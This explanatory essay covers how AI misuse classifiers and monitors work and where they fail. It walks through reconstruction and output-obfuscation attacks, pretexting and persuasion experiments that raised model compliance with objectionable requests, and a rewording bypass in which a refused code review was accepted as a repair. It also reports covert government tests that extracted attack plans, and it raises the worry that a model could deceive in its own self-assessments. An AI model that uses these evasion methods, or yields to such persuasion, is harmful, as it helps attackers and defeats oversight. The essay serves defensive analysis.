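Conversational context can get past a classifier in three ways. The parts of a request may look harmless until someone puts them together. An answer may be impossible to interpret without the question. The purpose of a request may depend on facts that aren't in the text.

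### A filter for a surprise party

Suppose everyone in an office uses the same chat assistant, including Dana, whose colleagues are planning a surprise party for her on Friday. To keep the secret, her colleagues install a filter that has to stop the assistant from discussing the party with anyone.

A colleague pastes a list of eighty errands for the week into an assistant and asks for a plan for Friday. Three of the errands, listed far apart, are to collect a cake, have everyone sign a card and book a room for five o'clock. An input classifier finds only ordinary errands, but the assistant recognizes that these three belong together and writes a plan for a party.

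Suppose a user tells an assistant that she'll call Friday's get-together "the budget review", and later asks when people should arrive. The assistant replies that the budget review starts at five and that everyone should come ten minutes early. An output classifier, which reads only the reply, would classify it as being about an actual budget meeting, because the user explained the name earlier in the conversation.

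A third colleague asks whether Dana is free at five on Friday. Dana's manager asks the same question in the same words because he wants to talk about her holiday dates. The filter should stop the colleague's request and allow the manager's, but it can't distinguish them from anything in either conversation.

| Case | Input classifier | Output classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of errands | Reads ordinary errands | Can catch the party plan if the answer is plainly worded | Can catch the plan as the assistant assembles it |
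| "Budget review" | Reads the new name, but has to decide before there is an answer | Reads about a meeting | Can interpret the answer using the new name |
| Dana's calendar | Reads a normal question | Reads a normal answer | Reads a normal question and a normal answer |

The list of errands contains everything a classifier needs, so a better classifier could solve that case. In the budget review, the information is in the conversation, but the output classifier doesn't receive it. Even a better classifier couldn't solve the calendar case, because only the colleague knows the fact that matters.

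### Two weaknesses in the 2025 system

The list of errands and the budget review resemble the two evasions that Cunningham and colleagues found in Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. These were reconstruction attacks, in which the model reassembles a scattered request, and output obfuscation attacks, in which it disguises its answer. A good reader can recognise some disguises from the answer alone, but others make sense only to someone who has read the earlier conversation.

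Attackers could also combine the two, hiding the request from the input classifier and the answer from the output classifier.

An exchange classifier can help with scattered requests as well as disguised answers, even though the input classifier already had all the pieces of a scattered request. Cunningham and colleagues found that these scattered attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer. The main model put the pieces together in its answer, and the reassembled text tended to resemble the codes that the classifier had already learned to flag.

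### How much did the exchange classifier help?

The researchers had red-teamers attack both designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
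| Attempts per vulnerability | About 53,000 | 113,000 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find one of those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts per vulnerability against the exchange classifier, even though it refused about half as much ordinary traffic. Context can help a classifier recognize harmless answers as well as harmful ones. In the office, an answer about candles and a cake looks suspicious alone but harmless after a question about a client's wedding.

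However, two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. If red-teamers had found one more in the exchange classifier, its advantage would have shrunk from a factor of about 2.1 to 1.4. The exchange classifier received about 25% of all the attempts, so if the two designs were equally strong and vulnerabilities turned up at random, it should have had between three and four of the 15 vulnerabilities. The chance of it having two or fewer would still be about 1 in 4, so luck could easily explain the difference.

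Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the attempts as independent. A red-teamer may submit thousands of variations on one idea, so 226,000 attempts could include far fewer ideas. The times are also self-reported, and the 100 hours come from a single attack.

A later result makes luck a less likely explanation. The researchers' first cascade, which also used exchange classifiers, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as the single exchange classifier. Together, the two had seven in 795,000 attempts. If all the designs were equally strong, the chance of a result that low would be about 8%. But the cascade used newer classifiers, and its red-teamers had different questions and were paid differently, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide.

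The two designs also guarded different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded the newer Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubted that this mattered much, but if it did, it could have biased the comparison in either direction. A newer model may refuse more of the attacks, which would make its classifier look better. It may also follow requests in complicated disguises more reliably, which would make its classifier look worse.

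A more serious problem is that the researchers changed two things at once. They replaced the small output classifier with a Haiku-sized one that also had more context, so the test can't separate the effect of a stronger classifier from the effect of the added context. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier that read only the answers would have shown how much the context added.

The case for the exchange classifier therefore rests on the reasoning as much as on the counts. Some disguised answers can't be interpreted without the question, and more training wouldn't help an output classifier with these because it never receives the question.

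### When the classifier understands less than the model

Giving a classifier the whole conversation only helps if the classifier can understand it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes tests of specialised filters sold for supervising language models. The filters recognised some known jailbreak patterns but did poorly on unfamiliar ones, and sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions asked directly. Simply asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked much better.

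This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, whose small trained classifiers beat a larger model given only instructions. The results probably differ because the small classifiers learned one narrow subject from many examples, while the commercial filters had to cover many kinds of harm. Specialised training can make up for weaker general understanding, but mainly on material similar to the training examples.

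A classifier can sometimes flag a message without understanding it, by treating any attempt to set up a code as suspicious. This would stop attacks that rely on such a code, but it would also flag harmless requests, because programmers have many ordinary reasons to encode text.

The gap in understanding between a classifier and the main model may widen as main models improve. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models could read disguised text that a smaller one couldn't, and classifiers are usually small because they have to use little compute. Probes partly avoid this problem because they use the main model's activations.

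More context can also mislead a classifier. Suppose a colleague tells the assistant that the party is a scene in a play she is writing, then asks for a schedule. An exchange classifier sees the story and may allow the answer because of it. An output classifier doesn't see the story, so the words "Dana's surprise party" in the answer would be enough to trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues note that running both classifiers together could give extra protection, though they tested the simpler arrangement without an output classifier.

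### What is missing from the exchange

An exchange classifier reads one conversation at a time. If four colleagues each ask the assistant about one part of the party, each conversation is complete and harmless, and the plan appears only when the four are combined. The same is true if one colleague asks all four questions in separate conversations or from separate accounts.

When a user splits up a project, the model isn't shown how the parts fit together, so the user has to divide the work sensibly and combine the answers correctly. This is harder for novices than for skilled users, and novices most need a model's help.

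The missing fact may also be the user's purpose. For example, an honest security tester and a thief may ask for the same exploit. The same problem arises in chemistry, where one answer could support either legitimate research or harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a benchmark that Scale AI developed with US government experts to test whether models help with such requests.

This kind of benchmark can test whether a model detects signs of harmful intent in the text, but a chemist who makes up a plausible explanation may leave no such signs.

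### Keeping the records

Reviewers need records of past conversations to find a project that someone has split across them. This is Anthropic's main reason for its 30-day retention rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. It also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which may be visible only across many requests.

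The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards each request after processing it. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want this because their prompts contain confidential information. The rule didn't change anything for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for safety purposes.

Anthropic employees can read a retained conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations in software that prevents copying, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. The company said it wouldn't train new Claude models on the data.

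These limits reduce the loss of privacy, but the customer still has to trust Anthropic with the text. In September, Anthropic announced a different system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), with the monitoring data kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that the system entered public beta on 24 November.

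According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This works well when the customer is the victim. Anthropic says some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, and a company whose account has been taken over has good reason to investigate. An alert is much less useful if the customer is behind the misuse. Keeping each company's data separate should also make it harder to notice one attacker using accounts at several companies.

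OpenAI has been testing another approach, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI then learns about the problem even if the customer doesn't want it to. But a signal is hard to check without the text, and most alerts about rare events are false.

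### Reviewing conversations together

The simplest way to use the records is to count each account's flags, which can identify a harmful user even when the monitor can't reliably judge any single conversation. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. An honest user with 50 conversations has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting five or more flags. If another user splits up a harmful project so well that the monitor flags just 10% of the conversations, the chance of at least five flags in 50 conversations is about 57%.

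The calculation assumes that flags are independent. In practice, the same subject repeatedly triggers the same false positive, so a working penetration tester could get five flags in a morning. Reviewers can use the count to choose which conversations to check, but they still have to read them.

Counting flags also fails if the individual parts are harmless. A question about Dana's calendar is no more suspicious than any other question about a calendar, so the classifier would flag the party planners no more often than other users. Finding them requires comparing the content of different conversations.

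One method is hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. In the system, which Anthropic developed for models that operate a computer, a language model summarises individual interactions, then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see the overall pattern without reading everything. The room, the cake and the card could then appear in one paragraph. But each summary leaves something out, and a good summary would drop details like an isolated question about a room. Sumers and colleagues call the method early research with room to improve.

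Comparing accounts is even harder, because the reviewer first has to work out which ones are connected. A business account can have thousands of honest users, and two accounts with similar questions may belong to students on the same course.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

All these reviews need a good first reading of each conversation, and running a strong separate model on every conversation would be expensive. In self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues described in October 2026, the model that has just answered does this first reading. It flags a potentially harmful request, names the kind of harm, gives a priority score for human review, reports whether it refused, and explains its assessment in a sentence.

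Because of caching, the only extra work in the assessment is reading a short instruction and writing a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to the compute used for answering, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

Self-assessment addresses the gap in understanding because the judge is as capable as the model that answered. 凤凰网 describes a test on four models of different sizes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of the harmful conversations and the largest 96%. This trend is what you would expect if a judge's understanding limits how much it catches, though the figures aren't directly comparable with the 78% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Fable 5.

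The method also seems to generalise. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model still detected them almost as well. This suggests that the model uses general knowledge of what is harmful instead of matching new conversations to examples.

Self-assessment works much less well as a live safeguard. 凤凰网 reports that using the assessments to block answers reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts failed and adjust. A false-positive rate of 1% would also be too high for blocking, since it is twenty times the share of traffic that the January 2026 classifiers flagged. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and groups the flags by organisation each night. Accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to its safety team.

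This means the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews it, which is too late to stop someone who needed a single piece of information. Review is more useful against misuse that continues for days or weeks. In September, for example, the assessments led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams. In another case, Anthropic used them to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse in one business customer's traffic, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

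O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects to using a model to judge a request it has just been persuaded to help with. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. If the false story still influences the main model during the assessment, the model may approve its own mistake. O'Shei recommends keeping outside controls that the model's arguments can't override.

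Some evidence suggests that persuasion doesn't carry over completely. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that models often answered requests they could correctly identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 did this up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. But the models judged each request separately, without the conversation that had led them to answer it, so the result only partly answers O'Shei's objection.

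The independence problem extends to training. Claude learned to write its assessments from examples produced by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is likely to inherit that model's blind spots. A future model that learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments.

Self-assessment can't reveal a user's real purpose, but an administrator can state it. 凤凰网 describes a test in which the assessment instruction included a note that the user had permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then accepted work on that system and still flagged attacks on others. Unlike a claim in the chat, the note comes from the administrator, so its reliability depends on whatever check the administrator made before writing it.

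## Is context manipulation a form of social engineering?

Only some context manipulation is social engineering. In security, social engineering means attacks that deceive people instead of breaking software. In a typical case, a caller tells a company's help desk that she works there, has lost her phone and needs a new password before a meeting. If the clerk resets the password, the caller gets into the account without finding a software flaw.

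The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists several definitions of *social engineering*. The narrow ones cover tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broader ones add gaining unauthorised access, or committing fraud, by winning the person's trust. In all of them, the target is a person. A definition that could also apply to machines is getting someone or something with access to act on a false or selective account that the target can't check.

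### The parts of a deception

The help-desk call works for three reasons. First, the caller has a pretext, an invented identity or situation. Synopsys' *What is social engineering* notes that attackers choose pretexts that are familiar to the target, and help desks hear from locked-out employees every day. Second, the clerk has to rely on the story because he can't see who is calling. Third, he is following a rule that would be right if the story were true, since a help desk is supposed to reset passwords for locked-out employees.

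NHIMG, an industry publisher on digital identity, describes social engineering as making a legitimate identity process work against the organisation that runs it. Careful people fall for these attacks because, like the clerk, they do their jobs correctly given what they know.

A false claim of permission to test a bank's security has all three parts. The user lies about being hired by the bank, neither the model nor the classifier can check with the bank, and helping her would be reasonable if the claim were true.

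Someone who splits a project across several conversations may say nothing false, but each conversation gives a selective account of the project. Selective accounts are also common in attacks on people. Synopsys points out that an attacker may want something that seems trivial, such as the name of a department manager, only because it helps with the next step.

Fiction is different because the user's claim can be true and the answer still dangerous. A user might ask for instructions for making a weapon and say they are for a novel, but the instructions would work just as well if they came from a novel. If a classifier lets the request through, it has applied its rule wrongly, whether or not the user is a novelist.

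| Type of manipulation | Is there a false or selective account? | Can the classifier check it? | Would helping be right if the account were true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of a job or permission | Yes | No | Often, for dual-use work |
| One project split across conversations | Yes, by omission | Not from one conversation | Usually |
| Fictional setting for dangerous instructions | Sometimes | It doesn't need to | No |
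| Disguised or scattered text | Not necessarily | It can decode the text, if it is capable enough | No |

So social engineering, in this strict sense, is possible only when a rule has exceptions. The rules for public chatbots forbid helping anyone with nerve agents, whatever their job, so a false identity can't make such help permissible. A story might still lower the classifier's score, but the developer can treat that as an error and train against it. Rules on penetration testing are harder to protect because the right answer depends on who is asking.

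### Government testers and four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios, a homemade bomb and a physical attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack.

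According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the report, the investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried ready-made prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-up messages based on each platform's answers and eventually got what they wanted. GAO calls the techniques common and has not published them.

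The investigators had planned to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms produced some in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. One company suspended the covert account only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

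GAO checked the information with a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and through its own research and surveillance. Brinsa explains that GAO called information "viable" if someone could probably act on a plan based on it, whether or not the attack would succeed. The investigators didn't build a device, and they couldn't verify every step. They also found mistakes, such as one platform putting roads in the wrong places (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

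The tests involved false identities, but it is less clear that a false story got the investigators past the safeguards. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. That suggests the company thought pretexts were involved. The failure of the ready-made prompts is also consistent with deception, since a good con artist adjusts the story to the listener's answers. But without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether deception or some other technique worked.

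The tests also don't show which safeguard failed. GAO used the platforms as a customer would, so it couldn't observe the classifiers separately from the models. Anthropic's published classifiers mainly target chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. On Claude, the model's own refusals may therefore have been the main safeguard against requests about a homemade bomb or a physical attack on the grid.

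GAO also didn't measure how much the platforms added to public sources. It says the platforms compiled existing information within hours rather than weeks or months. But the four tests covered only AI platforms, so they don't show how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine.

GAO tested each platform once and didn't disclose which one produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The results therefore can't be used to rank the companies, but they make it unlikely that success was rare. With an even chance on each platform, the investigators would have succeeded on all four only 1 time in 16.

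OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Brinsa contrasts this with GAO's verdict on the conversations as a whole. Both can be correct, because three bad answers may be enough, or many acceptable answers may add up to a plan, like the errands for the surprise party.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since then. The tests were also done before Anthropic released Fable 5. Newer models may well do better, but Brinsa is right that the companies' assurances can't replace new tests.

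### Experiments on persuasion

Because GAO kept its messages secret, its tests can't show which features of a message make a model more likely to comply. Researchers can find out by comparing a model's responses to two nearly identical messages, only one of which attempts to persuade the model.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who popularised the principles, is a co-author. Across 28,000 conversations, using the principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%. The title refers to a request for the model to insult the user, which poses little danger.

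The team then ran a stricter version on newer models, published as Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Each request asked for help making one of six regulated substances, mostly drugs. For each of the seven principles there was a persuasive message and a control message of similar length, tone and context, and the researchers ran every combination 500 times:

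3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 messages × 500 = 126,000 conversations

A language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people.

| Principle | Idea behind it | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | People stay consistent with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
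| Liking | People help those they like | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | People value what may soon be unavailable | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | People do what others like them do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% |

Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* says that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance, but these figures give a factor of about 1.9.

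Individual cases varied much more than the averages. In one, a claimed family tie raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. The researchers warn against treating the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on each message's wording.

The largest increase was for commitment, which doesn't require a lie. The user gets help with an easier request before making the harder one. By the strict definition this isn't social engineering, although con artists do something similar. A simpler explanation is that the earlier helpful answer stays in the context window and probably makes another helpful answer a more likely continuation.

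The researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. They think models learn from human text that people tend to comply after certain social cues, and that training on human ratings then strengthens the habit by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. The models sometimes identified flattery in their written reasoning, and the newer models resisted persuasion better. Persuasion increased their compliance by 16 percentage points, compared with almost 40 in the first study. But the first study also used an easier request, so the difference can't be credited entirely to better training or reasoning.

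These results don't carry over directly to the most dangerous requests. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, because persuasion can't change a compliance rate that always stays at 0% or 100%. That choice makes sense for studying persuasion, but it leaves out the requests that developers have trained models most firmly to refuse. All three models are also smaller versions of their makers' products, and none is current.

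Most importantly, both studies measured the models' refusals and didn't test a separate classifier. Researchers could run the same matched messages through a classifier to see whether a claim of authority alone lowers its score. If it did, the classifier would share the models' weakness. Otherwise, the classifier would catch requests that the model had accepted because of the claim.

### Where the comparison breaks down

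IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* says social engineering attacks exploit trust, authority, fear and social compliance rather than technical flaws. A classifier has no such social responses. It feels no loyalty to an employer, fear of a manager or embarrassment about asking a supposed executive for proof, and fatigue doesn't change its threshold.

The main model is more like the clerk. TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks* notes that many of these attacks rely on people's willingness to be helpful. Developers deliberately train models to be helpful too.

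A classifier can still have a statistical weakness that looks like trust. If hospitals appear mostly in its harmless training examples, mentioning a hospital may lower the harm score it gives a harmful request. The attacker benefits as they would from a clerk who trusts doctors, but here the developer can add harmful examples that mention hospitals and retrain the classifier.

Repetition is where a classifier is much worse off than a person. A clerk who has turned down the same caller twice will be suspicious the third time and may warn colleagues. A classifier that reads only the current conversation starts afresh whenever the user opens a new one. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

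1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a caller who gets three tries has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone with 500 tries has a more than 99% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since resending the same text will usually get the same score, and small variations tend to fail together. But an attacker can automate the variations, which is hard to do with phone calls to a suspicious clerk. Counting flags for each account partly makes up for the classifier's lack of memory of earlier attempts, though an attacker may open new accounts.

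A story that fools one clerk may fail with another, who has different habits. But every copy of a classifier has the same weights, so a message that works once will probably work for everyone until the developer finds out. A single update then fixes every copy, whereas a company has to train its clerks one by one.

Some evasions have no social element. A cipher, for example, makes a request unreadable to the classifier instead of giving it a reason to allow the request. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected used ciphers. The collection doesn't cover all real attacks, but it is a reason to doubt the claim by Meincke and colleagues that the vulnerability is "sociological, not technical". Their experiments found a sociological vulnerability, but technical ones exist too.

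The remedies differ too. A more capable classifier may decode a cipher, but it can't do much about a well-made lie.

### Checking outside the conversation

Companies can't expect help desk clerks to detect every lie, so they change the procedure. For example, the clerk hangs up and calls the employee back on the number in the company's records. The caller's story then matters much less, because the clerk is relying on a number the caller didn't supply.

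A short calculation shows why an unsupported claim is such poor evidence. After new evidence, the odds that a user is honest are

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given honest) / P(evidence given attacker)

Suppose 99 honest people ask for an exploit for every attacker who does. If 60% of the honest people say they have permission, and every attacker does too, the odds that someone who says this is honest are 99 × 0.6 / 1, or about 59 to 1. That is lower than the original 99 to 1, so the claim is slight evidence against honesty. Now suppose 90% of honest users can pass an outside identity check but only 2% of attackers can. Among those who pass, the odds are 99 × 0.9 / 0.02, or about 4,500 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the results differ because passing a check is much harder for an attacker than typing a sentence.

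A classifier should therefore give little weight to a claim that would unlock restricted content, but it can give more weight to statements that count against the user. Someone who says they want to hurt a neighbour gains nothing from the admission, so it is much better evidence than a claim to be a doctor.

Verified access and administrator notes can both supply this evidence from outside the chat. A paid account isn't enough. GAO's investigators paid for three of their four accounts to get higher usage limits, and the companies learned nothing from the payments about what the investigators intended to do.

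Checks outside the conversation also give attackers a new target. Attackers can forge documents, take over a verified account, or use ordinary social engineering on a person, such as the support agent in NHIMG's example who grants emergency access. Moving the check out of the conversation helps only if the people and systems that perform it are harder to fool than the classifier was.

Even a sound identity check can't establish a user's purpose, because a real penetration tester can lie about a job. The developer can limit the damage by tying permission to particular systems as well as to a person. A tester with permission to attack only one bank's servers would then need more than a false story to get help attacking another bank's.

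## How serious is a given bypass?

A bypass can be as minor as getting a model to do a harmless task that its classifier blocks out of caution, or as serious as unlocking everything the developer wanted to block. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about where one bypass fell between these extremes, and Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government hadn't objected. On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a way its researchers had found to bypass the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

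Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. Export controls imposed that evening barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, and would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

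Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security flaws, and it refused. When they reworded the request as one to repair the code, it accepted. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the code was a mix of open-source software with publicly known flaws and new software in which the researchers had planted flaws. So the researchers already knew about the flaws they were testing the model on.

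### Dangerous bypass or ordinary repair work?

The government's concern was about Mythos, the model behind Fable 5's classifiers. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't reach the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any bypass of the classifiers matters because it might give users access to Mythos's capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained about Anthropic's attitude, saying the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

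An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by raising the alarm.

The technical reason for concern is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to look for flaws, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*.

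Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and came to the opposite conclusion. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day, and that a model doing this work hasn't had its safeguards bypassed. She also predicted that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

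About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it, and Anthropic had chosen her, so the public had no review by an expert neither side had chosen.

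Anthropic's own tests supported her, since weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained anything new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained on harder code. A weaker model's training data may have included a description of a publicly known flaw, and a planted flaw may be easy to spot. A more informative test would use the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos can find, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test. If Fable 5 had found those flaws too, the officials would have had a much better case.

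### The repair and its price

Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, summarises a Wired report that officials would approve Fable 5 only if Anthropic stopped every bypass. Such a condition treats all bypasses as equally serious.

The government settled for a retrained classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

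The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

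Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flagged. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that these false positives were exactly what she had warned about. She also argued that the organisations most in need of help would never qualify for Mythos, so they would have to use the weaker fallback model.

Her prediction was about half right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but this hurt defenders. By September, Anthropic was letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, which made much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained an approved use.

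### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic's explanation of the June case depends on how far a bypass gets. A minor bypass gets into the safety margin and perhaps slightly beyond it, into ambiguous requests. The user gets something the classifier would have blocked, but probably nothing dangerous.

A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. For example, it might get the model to write one kind of exploit but fail on everything else. Anthropic usually considers these bypasses low to moderate in severity, because an attack tends to need more than one kind of help. A universal bypass unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, so the attacker can use it at every stage of an attack.

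When it restored access, Anthropic put every reported bypass of Fable 5 in the minor category, and it knew of no universal one. Its critics had mostly argued over whether the safeguards had failed, as in the separate dispute over Pliny's screenshots. These categories let Anthropic concede that a classifier had missed something while maintaining that the failure was small.

The categories leave some important cases unclear. A narrow bypass could be very serious if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that half the world's servers run. Anthropic also decides where the safety margin ends and danger begins, so someone who draws that line elsewhere might consider a bypass narrow but harmful when Anthropic calls it minor.

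### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of a more precise scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Security teams already use a similar system for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10.

The CJS scale rates jailbreaks on five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as serious as a low one.

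To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools do as much | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many types of attack |
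| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and a jailbreak scores higher if it helps experts as well as novices. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak that produces expert-level attack code could still score low on ease if hardly anyone can get it to work.

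Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model produces twenty possible exploits and only one works, the attacker needs enough expertise to tell which one, so the score is lower.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, like those in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

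### Why zero gain ends the scoring

Adding up the four scores may seem odd, because it lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. But Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", and addition makes more sense on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is roughly a product:

danger = gain × breadth × ease × discoverability

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

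log(danger) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If each axis score stands for one of these logarithms, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them.

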